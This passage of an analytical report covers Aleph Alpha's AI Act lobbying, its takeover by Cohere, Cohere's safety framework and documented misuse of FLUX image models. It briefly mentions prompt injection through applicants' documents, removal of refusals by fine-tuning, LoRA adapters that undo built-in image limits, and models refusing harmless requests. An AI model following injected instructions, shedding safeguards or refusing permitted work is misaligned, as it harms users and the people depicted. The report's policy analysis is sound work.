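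Luminous illustrates her point, since an office that used it could filter out hostile statements about Muslims but could not retrain the proprietary model or correct its training data. The computer analogy fails here because a language model, unlike a computer, composes the letter and may add prejudices the user never asked for. The analogy works better for deliberate misuse, but developers can help prevent that too. Aleph Alpha's safety training later made Pharia much less likely to give unsafe answers, without the company needing to know each customer's purpose.

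Andrulis could reply that Aleph Alpha's customers included some of Europe's largest companies and that it could not foresee or control what they did with its models. The company that chooses how a model is used also knows most about the people affected. Hacker's proposal took account of this by moving most risk management to the application, though it would also have set minimum standards for models, for example on training data. Developers and their customers would have had rights to information from each other, because neither has all the information needed to comply with the Act.

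Andrulis also objected to risk assessment on the grounds that a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so a company cannot work through a million possible applications in advance. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treated the lack of a fixed use as a reason to assess the model itself. European product safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, so a model without one escapes rules based on purpose. If the law regulates only uses, nobody has to examine the model before hundreds of companies build on it.

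Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, also disputed that the risks were unforeseeable. She told the committee that OpenAI itself had described many of GPT-4's risks, and that a model that tends to make things up is a poor choice for medical diagnosis. She added that if engineers could not build a car with brakes, society would give up the car rather than the brakes.

Her diagnosis example also supports part of Andrulis's argument. A developer can measure how often its model makes things up, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. Invented answers in 5% of cases might be tolerable for advertising slogans but dangerous in a hospital. This is a good reason for the developer to measure general weaknesses and the customer to judge them for a particular purpose, but a weak one for exempting the developer from testing. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam,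 agreed that nobody could predict all the risks, and concluded that the law should require continuous monitoring and leave room for independent audits.

Aleph Alpha's argument about cost was more convincing. In his written submission to the hearing, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis put the company's funding at €28 million, about a thousandth of OpenAI's. Article 28b would have required expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, and he asked how a small company was supposed to provide it. He wrote that the draft was already costing money because customers were anticipating its requirements in contract negotiations.

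Some compliance costs are the same for small and large developers. A hypothetical €1 million assessment would use up 3.6% of €28 million but only 0.004% of €28 billion. Hacker warned that such costs could leave the market to Google and Microsoft. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* likewise argued that applying every duty in full to every provider was unnecessary and would strengthen the leading companies.

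But this is an argument for sparing small developers, which the law can do without exempting all models. Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin AI risk centre KIRA, proposed applying strict rules only to the strongest models in an interview with Table.Media on 24 November. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* warned that exempting all models would put the regulatory burden mainly on smaller businesses using AI, while the few large companies that develop the models regulated themselves. Aleph Alpha also soon became much better able to pay for an assessment. By January 2024 it had raised more than $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law, though it was still far behind OpenAI.

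The two-tier compromise addressed much of the cost argument. Table.Media's opinion piece *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) argued that the compromise benefited European start-ups and did not harm companies such as Aleph Alpha. The company's remaining complaint, that the terms were unclear, was reasonable because a small provider can't easily wait years for a court to interpret them.

Finally, Andrulis argued that dependence on US providers was a risk. He told the committee that Europe needed at least one hand on the steering wheel. He said US companies were pushing customers into cloud services without explaining how their models worked. In his view, customers could hardly use a system responsibly if they could neither understand it nor run it on their own servers. Helberger shared some of this concern and asked whether providers should be free to shut down a service without notice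 when whole businesses might depend on it.

A European model isn't safer just because it is European, and ownership can change, as Aleph Alpha's takeover by a Canadian company shows. More importantly, duties on models would also have applied to US providers selling in Europe. Andrulis wanted those providers to explain their methods to customers, and a documentation duty is an obvious way to make them do so. He replied that the proposed duties went too far and would drive out the European suppliers that customers needed as an alternative. That argument supports lighter documentation rules, but it doesn't support keeping disclosure voluntary for companies that, by his own account, were refusing it.

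### Andrulis on AI risk and the US companies' warnings

Andrulis opened his testimony on 24 May 2023 by calling AI one of the greatest opportunities and challenges in human history. The danger he stressed was economic. He said he did not expect everyone to suddenly become unemployed and was more worried that other countries would use AI faster and better than Germany. His written submission discusses competition, dependence and the cost of regulation, but does not mention human extinction or a loss of control over AI.

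In the same submission, he wrote that Europe could not stop or slow the technology's development but could shape it to some extent. He also found it "not surprising" that wealthy companies outside Europe were calling for strong regulation, because they could meet the requirements with "armies of lawyers" and start-ups could not. Muller, by contrast, suggested at the hearing that if even OpenAI wanted legal guardrails, that was further evidence that the technology needed them.

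Andrulis's explanation leaves open whether the warnings were justified, because a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. It also fits poorly with the companies' conduct later that year, when Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against strict rules for foundation models. They would have had little reason to do so if those rules had been such an advantage to them. They may have wanted regulation in general while opposing the duties in the Parliament's draft, which is close to what Aleph Alpha said about itself.

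### Later positions on loosening or delaying the Act

Aleph Alpha's trade association had supported the three governments in November 2023, when KI Bundesverband (2023) called concrete plans for foundation models impractical and inflexible. By 26 January 2024, with Germany's approval of the Act in doubt, the association was mainly worried about delay. KI Bundesverband (2024) still criticised the Act's definition of AI, but warned that letting the law fail might do more damage, because European elections and the formation of a new Commission could then leave companies unsure for months how to introduce AI products. Andrulis had complained about uncertainty in May 2023, and postponing the law would have prolonged it.

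Aleph Alpha's more recent lobbying accepts the Act and focuses on how authorities apply it. In the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), dated 31 July 2026, the company asks authorities to apply the Act practically and with little bureaucracy, interpret it the same way across the EU, and protect the interests of providers based in Germany. The entry contains no request to delay the Act or remove the duties on models. It now lists copyright as a separate subject, in line with Andrulis's wish in 2023 to keep copyright out of AI regulation. The company reported spending €50,001 to €60,000 on lobbying in 2025, more than in 2023 but still equivalent to only half a full-time post.

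Aleph Alpha's business had also changed by July 2025, when it was preparing to sign parts of the EU's code of practice. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the company's work now included fine-tuning other companies' models. Such a company benefits when the original developer has to document how a model was trained and its known weaknesses. With Kolibri, Aleph Alpha has since become a provider of its own model again, so it has reasons both to want this documentation from others and to keep its own duties light.

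The argument about small companies has survived better than the demand to regulate only uses. In *Nationale Durchführung der KI-Verordnung der EU (EU AI Act)* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, an academy linked to the trade association asks Germany to consider the needs of its AI companies when it implements the Act, because many are start-ups or small and medium-sized businesses.

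## Aleph Alpha's move to enterprise software and its takeover by Cohere

In 2023 Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Its business then shifted from models to software that helps customers use them. In 2026 it agreed to become part of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses and governments. The shift and the takeover both affect who tests the models and who deals with the remaining risks.

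### Why the company stopped competing on large models

When Aleph Alpha announced its largest financing round in November 2023, it still wanted to compete on the models themselves. It planned to spend the money on "category-defining research on foundation models" as well as on products and sales. The round totalled more than $500 million, and one of the lead investors was Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Aleph Alpha could not spend all of this on training, because the total included licences that investors agreed to buy in advance and commitments to joint business development.

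Less than a year later, the company launched PhariaAI and turned to helping organisations use AI. By April 2026 it had given up developing large language models like those behind ChatGPT and was focusing on specialised applications for companies, according to Reuters' *Kanadische Cohere übernimmt deutsche KI-Firma Aleph Alpha* (2026).

The most likely reasons for Aleph Alpha's move to enterprise software are cost and weak results. Pharia scored well below Meta's free Llama model of similar size, so customers had little reason to pay for Pharia's general abilities. Catching up would have required far more computing power, which few companies with revenue below €1 million could have justified buying.

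Marchandon reports that Jonas Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and left the company in 2026. Ilhan Scheer, now co-chief executive, described the new focus in September 2026 as "specialized language models for governments and regulated industries".

That description still includes making models, and in October Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, which it had trained from scratch. Scheer told cash.ch that sovereignty in AI depends on being able to develop the technology oneself, as well as on customers' control over how they use it. The company has stopped competing with the largest laboratories but still trains models, so it now has to make safety decisions both as a model developer and as the supplier of the software around the model.

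### What deployment software can and cannot control

PhariaAI connects an organisation's staff to a language model. The organisation might use it to build a search tool for its own files. Safety work then takes place mainly while the application is in use, and the main decisions are who may use it, which documents it can reach and how staff can check its answers.

An example of this kind of work is the document assistant that Aleph Alpha provided to the administration of Baden-Württemberg before launching PhariaAI. If an official asks such an assistant how to handle a late application for housing benefit, four kinds of control can make the answer safer.

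The first is on-premises operation, in which the model and software run on the authority's own servers. The question and the files stay inside the authority's network. An outside cloud company cannot read them, hand them to a foreign government or cut off the service.

Access control determines which files the official may see. The software should apply these permissions before it searches, so that the model receives relevant passages only from files the official may open. If the software searched everything and relied on the model to withhold restricted passages, a cleverly worded question might extract them. Permissions also offer little protection if the authority has fine-tuned the model on confidential files, because the information is then in the weights, which all users share.

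Source tracing links a model's answer to the passages it draws on. The software can list the documents it gave the model, or use a method such as AtMan to estimate which passages influenced the wording. An official who asks about a housing benefit deadline, for example, can then open the rule and check the deadline there.

An audit log records who asked what, which documents and model version the software used, and what the model answered. The log doesn't prevent mistakes, but if an applicant appeals, the authority can use it to find out how a wrong deadline got into its decision. The log contains personal data about applicants and staff, so the authority has to restrict access to it too.

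These controls work well against leaks and against errors a person can check, but they are much weaker against faults that look normal in each case. Suppose the model writes slightly colder letters to applicants with Turkish names. The official has permission to write each letter, the source is the correct rule, and the log shows nothing unusual. To notice the problem, someone would have to generate many pairs of letters to applicants who differ only in name and compare them.

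An authority could run this test itself, but every other authority using the model would have to repeat it. The developer could run it once before release, and could also correct the training data if the result was bad.

| Problem | What the authority's software can do | What depends on the model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official sees a confidential file | Search only the files that the official may open | Keeping confidential data out of the original training |
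| The model invents a deadline | Show the source so that the official can check it | How often the model makes things up |
| Letters are colder to some groups | Keep the letters for later comparison | Training data and bias tests before release |
| An applicant's document contains a hidden instruction | Keep the assistant away from email and other systems | How often the model follows such instructions |
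| A stranger downloads the weights and asks for malicious code | Nothing | Refusals, and whether they survive fine-tuning |

The last row matters for Kolibri, because a ministry's permissions and logs have no effect on a copy that someone else has downloaded.

On-premises operation also makes some safety work harder. The supplier cannot watch for misuse on a server it cannot access, and if it finds a fault in the model, the customer has to install the fix. Large authorities with technical staff can manage this, but a small municipality might never look at the logs.

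### The takeover

On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they planned to combine. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and his Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, praised the plan at a press conference that day. Cohere's chief financial officer, François Chadwick, gave Reuters no financial details, but the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Cohere would hold 90% of the combined company. Marchandon puts the combined value at around $20 billion at the time.

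Aleph Alpha's sales can hardly explain that figure. Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, hundreds of times Aleph Alpha's last published revenue. Cohere was probably paying less for revenue than for researchers, contacts with German authorities and the support of Schwarz Group. In ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*, Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the deal technically an acquisition but expected the two sides to share power because the German side was bringing capital and political backing.

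The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. In their announcement, Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) wrote that the business would operate worldwide as Cohere, with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office would remain as a research centre. Scheer would become Cohere's chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach would become its chief research officer. Both appointments depend on the deal closing.

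In September the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. It does not appear to have closed by early December. In late November the news agency dpa-AFX still described the merger as agreed, and neither company seems to have announced its completion since.

Schwarz Group has several interests in the takeover. It is a shareholder and customer of Aleph Alpha, and it promised Cohere €500 million in what the companies call structured financing, on unpublished terms. Its cloud service, STACKIT, is to host the combined company's products. Marchandon reports that Schwarz is also spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips. Having a large AI company as a tenant would help pay for the campus.

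Schwarz leads Cohere's current financing round, in which the Canadian government and the US chipmaker Nvidia are also taking part. The technology site digital-magazin.de reports in *Cohere* that the target is up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, but that Cohere has confirmed only a first closing and has not published the amount received so far. Cohere wants to use part of the money to develop models that can compete with the best in the world, a more ambitious goal than the specialised software to which Aleph Alpha had retreated.

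The combined company may also take on customers that Aleph Alpha's earlier terms restricted. Aleph Alpha prohibited military applications of its Pharia models. In their April announcement, *Souveräne KI für die Welt*, Cohere and Aleph Alpha named the defence industry among their target markets. Much of the work for defence customers could be ordinary office work, but the companies did not explain which military uses, if any, they would refuse.

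### The federal stake and its guarantees

The German government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, as dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026) reported on 26 November. The digital ministry confirmed the plan after the magazine Der Spiegel revealed it. The stake would give the government extensive special rights.

A ministry spokesman said the government would receive "specific governance guarantees that safeguard the goal of digital sovereignty", as translated in NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Cohere would commit to helping Germany become more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and development, and investment in the country.

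None of these commitments concerns what a model does or what people can do with it. Cohere could keep every job in Heidelberg, expand its research there and still release a model that readily writes malicious code. According to the news report *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, the spokesman gave these commitments as examples, so the agreement could contain others. But if the government had negotiated a right to see safety tests or delay a dangerous release, it would have had good reason to say so.

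Sovereignty and safety are easy to confuse, partly because the German word "Sicherheit" can mean either safety or security. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, used the word in the April announcement to name one of the values that Canada and Germany share. In its safety documents, Cohere distinguishes safety, which means that a model does not produce harmful output, from security, which means keeping intruders away from systems and data. Sovereignty concerns who controls the system. It overlaps only a little with safety but a great deal with security, since a ministry that runs its own servers is less exposed to foreign companies and courts.

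Control makes some safety work easier. A ministry with its own copy of a model can test one version thoroughly, knowing that the supplier will not replace it overnight. It can also inspect the weights and keep using the model if the supplier goes out of business. But the ministry has to carry out these checks itself, and the quoted guarantees do not require anyone to do so, so a model under its complete control can still give applicants the wrong deadline.

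Sovereignty is a matter of degree here too. dpa-AFX describes Cohere's technology as designed to work independently of the large US data-centre operators, which would protect a German authority if one of them ended its service. However, Cohere's investors include Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce and Cisco, and the company lists San Francisco among its headquarters. An authority that wants to avoid any US influence would need to consider these ties as well as the location of Cohere's servers.

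The government is considering a larger stake, for which it may pay much more than one euro. Der Spiegel, citing parliamentary sources, reported that the money could come from a confidential €4 billion item in the 2027 federal budget. Earlier reports had linked that item to the nuclear company Urenco. A larger stake would give Germany more influence, but also a financial interest in Cohere's growth. The government is also a potential customer, as Wildberger has said it will have to use AI on a large scale in public administration.

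It could use both roles to ask Cohere for more guarantees on safety. One could require Cohere to give an independent tester access to each new model before release and to withhold the weights if the tester found a specified danger. Another could require Cohere to publish how often a model makes things up in German administrative work. Neither would conflict with the promises on jobs and investment.

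### Cohere's safety framework

Unlike Aleph Alpha, Cohere has published a policy that it presents as a safety framework. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Cohere and other AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Cohere did so in February 2025 with the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists it among twelve published policies.

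#### Risks covered

In the framework, Cohere (2025) divides risks from its models into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime, and harmful output in normal use, such as inaccurate statements that harm a person or group. It separately covers attacks on its own systems, including model theft and manipulation of training data.

Cohere then judges how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business setting. It rates discrimination in summaries of job applications high on both counts, and insecure code medium to high. It rates malware as severe but unlikely because companies usually control how employees use their tools, and rates the production of child sexual abuse material as unlikely for the same reason.

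This approach makes sense for a model that only a bank's employees can use. Discrimination in hiring is a more immediate danger there than a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and a company with limited time should test for it first. Cohere acknowledges that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. But so would a model that anyone can download, since no employer restricts what it may do for a stranger at home. Marchandon describes Cohere's Command models as open source, so Cohere cannot assume that every user works under an employer's restrictions.

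#### No thresholds for catastrophic risks

Cohere rejects thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which it says other developers use for risks such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. In an accompanying post, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks".

Its main argument is that the evidence was weak because studies of biological risk often looked only at access to information, ignored the later steps an attacker would have to complete, and did not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Both objections are reasonable, since a model that repeats what a search engine finds in a minute adds little danger, and a correct recipe is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out.

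These objections are a reason to design better tests, but they do not show that the risk is small. A controlled laboratory trial with novices would address both objections. Cohere called for more research on methods but did not promise to test its own models once a good test was available. Waiting for evidence is also riskier for a developer of downloadable models, because it cannot recall them if the evidence shows that they are dangerous.

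#### The rule for launching a model

Cohere considers a model safe and secure enough to launch when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". It investigates and corrects any such regression before release. The chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a model is ready, with authority delegated by the chief executive.

The rule is clear about the point of comparison and could catch a model that discriminates more or is easier to attack than its predecessor. But it sets no fixed standard. If the old model gave unsafe answers to 35% of test prompts, as Pharia's control version did in Aleph Alpha's test, a new model that also reached 35% would pass. Small declines could also add up, because Cohere does not define "significant". If it ignored increases of less than one percentage point, five releases that each added 0.9 points could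 raise the rate of unsafe answers from 5% to 9.5%.

The other weakness is more serious for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an old model could not find unknown faults in software and its successor can. Criminals may find the new model much more useful, but Cohere's present rule would not make the company stop and consider safeguards, because getting better at a task is not a regression. A threshold on the ability itself would trigger that review.

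#### Testing and monitoring

Some of Cohere's other measures are more specific than anything in Aleph Alpha's Pharia model card. Before major releases, Cohere has independent testers try to break into the software packages that contain its models. It red-teams during development and after launch, sometimes with outside groups such as the US standards agency NIST. It also tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and notes that such refusals can be discriminatory, for instance if a model more often declines to summarise applications that are not in English.

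Customers can choose between safety settings. The "strict" mode blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, while the "contextual" mode lets a teacher or journalist ask about violent historical events. Cohere looks for abuse where it can see how customers use a model, and it can close accounts. When a customer runs the model privately, Cohere has no access to the data and leaves monitoring to the customer. Responsibility is divided in much the same way at Aleph Alpha.

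#### Outside assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the most detailed outside assessment, gave Cohere the lowest score of the twelve companies it covered. It scored the companies' published policies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then weighted the results.

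| | Cohere | Median | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% |

The criteria are demanding. Anthropic had the highest overall score with only 34%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%. The criteria are also designed for catastrophic risks, so a company that declines to plan for those risks was bound to score badly. Stelling and her colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score reflects. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which came third, to write its framework.

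These limits explain only part of Cohere's score. It scored 7% for governance, which covers matters such as internal audits and independent oversight of decisions. These are useful whether a company is worried about pandemics or insecure code. Cohere did relatively better on measures that reduce risk, scoring 12%, ahead of Naver, Magic and xAI. The difference fits the framework, which is more specific about security controls than about who can challenge a decision to launch.

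Cohere promised to update the framework as its practices developed. In early December 2026, 22 months after publication, Cohere's website still presented version 1.0, and no later version seems to have appeared.

### Whether the framework will apply to Aleph Alpha's models

Neither company has said publicly whether Cohere's framework will cover models developed in Heidelberg. They did not mention it in their September announcement and promised details about products and integration later. Aleph Alpha released Kolibri in October, while the deal was still pending, so Cohere's launch rule probably did not apply to it.

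If Cohere extended the framework to Heidelberg, later versions of Kolibri would undergo outside security tests and regular red-teaming. Aleph Alpha would also have to examine whether its models refuse too many requests, which it did not report doing for Pharia. Cohere would need to settle who decides on releases, because the framework gives that power to the chief scientist and Weinbach is to become chief research officer.

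The framework would add less protection against deliberate misuse of downloaded weights. Cohere's list of fine-tuning risks includes malicious instructions hidden in a prompt and leaks of sensitive information, but not the removal of a model's refusals.

This gap would matter more if the combined company built stronger models. Cohere has also announced that it will acquire the cybersecurity company AISLE, and skills that help defenders find software flaws can also help attackers. Computing power may no longer be the obstacle it was for Aleph Alpha. A twentieth of the chips planned for Schwarz's campus could train a model with 10²⁵ operations in under three months, even if each ran no faster than the chips that trained Pharia. Under the EU AI Act, that model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and Cohere would have to assess the large-scale dangers that its own framework sets aside.

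## How FLUX models have been misused

Journalists and the company itself found most of the known faults in Aleph Alpha's language models through tests. For Black Forest Labs' FLUX models, there is also evidence of misuse in practice. Users of the chatbot Grok generated fake pictures of politicians with FLUX, and a pro-Russian campaign probably used it to make fake pictures of riots. People have also published more than a thousand modified versions of FLUX that generate images of real individuals, nearly all of them women.

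### Grok in August 2024

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image generation to Grok in mid-August 2024, about two weeks after Black Forest Labs launched. Paying subscribers to Musk's social network X typed in a description, and Grok returned a picture that FLUX.1 had generated. The new feature lacked most of the safeguards that were standard in the industry, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. The newspaper's journalists reviewed pictures of Donald Trump flying a plane into the World Trade Center, the prophet Muhammad holding a bomb, and Kamala Harris and other famous women in lingerie.

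Few people would have taken these for real photographs. NPR (2024) used Grok to generate more plausible pictures, which looked like security-camera footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes. The US presidential election was less than three months away, and false stories about such ballot stuffing had circulated widely after the previous one.

Most other image generators blocked requests for real people, trademarked characters or illegal activities, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s AI Image Generator Will Make Pictures of Almost Anything* (2024). GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* mentions a reported ban on nudity in Grok's images but notes that there was no detailed public policy. Startup Daily's *Elon Musk’s AI generator, Grok, is lacking filters* reports that users had already generated nudity. Both could be right if xAI had a rule but enforced it badly.

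A filter for famous names would have blocked many of these pictures, but not NPR's, because a fake picture of ballot stuffing doesn't have to show anyone famous. To block pictures like NPR's, xAI would have needed a rule about elections or a second model that checked each picture before the user saw it.

Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world". Goldman (2024) in Fortune described the lack of substantial guardrails as deliberate. NPR reported that Musk also reposted users' pictures and praise for the image generation feature, so he evidently knew how people were using it. X had not responded to the criticism when heise online published *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*.

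Black Forest Labs board member Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, publicly contrasted Grok's pictures with those from Google's Gemini, according to From the New World. Gemini had been heavily criticised earlier that year for refusing to depict white people in historical settings where nearly everyone was white. Midha presumably meant the comparison to favour FLUX. Refusing harmless requests is a fault in a model, but Google could correct Gemini's historical pictures without also allowing fake evidence of election fraud.

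xAI was in the best position to prevent the misuse. As the operator of the service, it could have added filters and closed accounts without changing FLUX.1 at all.

Black Forest Labs could also have made filters a condition of the partnership, or trained FLUX.1 without pictures labelled with politicians' names. Excluding those pictures would have been fairly effective inside Grok, where users could not retrain the model to add the missing faces. But it would also have prevented much legitimate satire, and it would not have stopped the ballot pictures.

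heise online pointed out that anyone could also use FLUX.1 outside Grok. Filters at xAI would therefore not have stopped a determined propagandist. But installing an image model takes some effort, whereas Grok gave X subscribers the generator and an audience in the same place.

Grok was involved in another scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images of adults and children. That scandal involved xAI's own image generator, Grok Imagine, not FLUX.

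### Operation Overload

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian disinformation campaign active since 2023. Its operators impersonate news organisations and public figures to spread false stories, mainly about Ukraine but also about elections and immigration in western Europe. Microsoft and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, have described it as aligned with the Russian government.

In June 2025 the London non-profit Reset Tech and the Finnish software company Check First published their third investigation of a pro-Russia disinformation campaign. They counted 230 separate fakes between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, according to Gilbert's WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The monthly rate more than tripled, which the researchers attributed to free online consumer AI tools. They could not identify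 most of these tools, but they named FLUX as one of them.

#### How the researchers identified FLUX

The campaign presented some of its pictures as showing Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. The researchers ran a number of pictures through SightEngine, a commercial service that estimates whether AI generated an image and which model was responsible. It gave a 99% likelihood that they came from FLUX. The researchers then prompted FLUX with discriminatory descriptions of Muslims and got pictures that closely resembled the campaign's.

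The 99% is the detector's estimate for one picture, not its accuracy rate. The estimate's weight as evidence depends on how often the detector wrongly attributes pictures to FLUX and how common FLUX pictures are among the fakes.

In a hypothetical example, the detector gives this high score to 90 of every 100 FLUX pictures and 2 of every 100 pictures from other generators. If FLUX made half of the campaign's pictures, 98% of those with the high score would be from FLUX. If FLUX made only a tenth, the figure would fall to 83%. High scores for several pictures make it less likely that the detector is wrong about all of them, but by less than one might expect, because pictures in the same style could all mislead it in the same way.

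The second test shows only that FLUX can produce pictures like these. To show that FLUX was the most likely source, the researchers would also have had to try other generators.

Together, the two tests make it probable that the campaign used FLUX. They do not establish which version, or whether its operators ran a downloaded copy or used someone else's website. A website's operator could have blocked the requests, but nobody could have done so if the campaign ran the model on its own computers.

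#### The company's reply

A Black Forest Labs spokesperson told WIRED that the company builds in "multiple layers of safeguards to help prevent unlawful misuse", including provenance metadata, which is attached to an image file and records that AI made the image. The spokesperson added that prevention also depends on cooperation with social media platforms and authorities.

Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech said the pictures she and her colleagues had reviewed contained no metadata. The safeguard Black Forest Labs had mentioned therefore gave platforms nothing to detect in these pictures. The company's software may have attached metadata that was later lost, since a screenshot copies a picture without it, or someone running the model on their own computer may have left it out.

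Filtering requests would also have had limited value. A website could reject openly racist descriptions, but a neutral description of a riot might produce much the same picture. Much of the deception was in the caption, which claimed that the picture showed migrants in a particular city, and an image model cannot check a caption that someone adds later.

#### How much FLUX contributed

FLUX was probably not the campaign's most important tool. Of the 587 fakes, 367 were videos, and many used cloned voices to attribute false statements to real people. In one, a French university lecturer appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD party. That leaves at most 220 pictures, websites and QR codes, although the videos may also have contained generated pictures.

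The research firm Graphika is sceptical about AI's effect on such campaigns in general. Its *Cheap Tricks*, which includes Operation Overload among its cases, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production but that quality remained low.

Low quality may matter less for this campaign than for others. Its operators emailed their own fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a news organisation would publish the material, even with a warning. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts over 700 recorded emails, while Gilbert gives a figure of up to 170,000. The figures are consistent if about 700 messages each went to around 240 recipients. Any tool that produces new pictures quickly helps a campaign keep fact-checkers busy, even if the pictures are unconvincing.

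### How an adapter changes FLUX

Grok's users, and perhaps the propagandists, used FLUX without modifying it. Most of the documented sexual misuse involves people who have altered the model, usually with a LoRA, an add-on file named after the training method, low-rank adaptation.

An image model consists of many layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large table of weights, *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the table, which takes a lot of memory. With a LoRA, the original weights stay frozen, and training produces two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The software multiplies these together and adds the result to the original:

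*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. *B* could have 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 3,000 columns. Together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as *W*. The small size limits how complicated the change can be, but learning one face or one style of drawing doesn't require a complicated change.

Most uses of this method are harmless. A furniture maker could train an adapter on photographs of a new chair and generate pictures of it in different living rooms. The same method works with photographs of a person, whether or not that person has agreed.

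An adapter can also undo limits that the developer has built into the weights. If the developer left nude pictures out of the training data, so that the model draws them poorly, an adapter trained on such pictures can supply what was missing. If the developer trained the finished model to avoid nude pictures, that training often suppresses the ability without erasing it, and a small change to the weights can bring it back. Home users don't need an adapter to get around filters outside the weights, because they can run the model without them.

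Some safeguards take more work to undo than others, so the developer's choices still matter. But once someone publishes an adapter that undoes them, other people need only download a small file.

### Adapters that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the most detailed count of deepfake models. It examines modified image models shared on Hugging Face and Civitai. It defines a deepfake model as one whose purpose is to depict an identifiable person, including in pictures that are not sexual.

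#### Civitai as a whole

The researchers first collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. These numbers cover all base models, not only FLUX. About 80% of the files were LoRAs.

Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the ordinary sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman. Creators tagged about 5,000 models "sexy" but only 77 "nude". The explicit tags probably understate how many creators intended sexual uses, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and an honest label would have drawn attention.

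A small group uploaded most of these models. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any, and one had uploaded 975. Tips on the site totaled about $1,500, so they can't have been most creators' motive.

#### FLUX and Stable Diffusion compared

The researchers then searched both sites for models whose names included FLUX or Stable Diffusion, the two leading families of open-weight image models. They removed rarely downloaded models and plain copies, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions.

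| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Models depicting a real person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7%) |
| Of these, on Civitai | 1,085 | 799 |
| Of these, on Hugging Face | 186 | 11 |
| Downloads of these from Civitai | 721,705 | 759,049 |
| Share of these depicting women | 97% | 95% |

In the first five months or so after FLUX's release, its deepfake models were downloaded from Civitai almost as many times as Stable Diffusion deepfake models had been since late 2022. The share of FLUX adapters on Civitai made for depicting real people was also rising, and was 44% in December 2024.

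Explicitly sexual FLUX models were less common, at 208, or about 5% of those examined. But they were downloaded about 291,000 times a month on Hugging Face, an eighth of all downloads of the FLUX models examined there. The researchers found 130 models that were both sexual and deepfakes, usually because they depicted performers in adult films. Working in adult films does not imply consent to appear in other people's generated pictures, and none of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

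#### What the numbers leave open

The 29% is a share of the FLUX models that were published, named as FLUX and downloaded fairly often. It does not mean that 29% of FLUX users make deepfakes. A company that trains an adapter on its own products has little reason to publish it, so the share among all adapters could be much lower.

The total of 1,271 probably leaves out many models. The search would not find a model named after an actress if its creator left out the word FLUX, or one that was kept private or shared in a closed group. However, a model posted on both sites could be counted twice.

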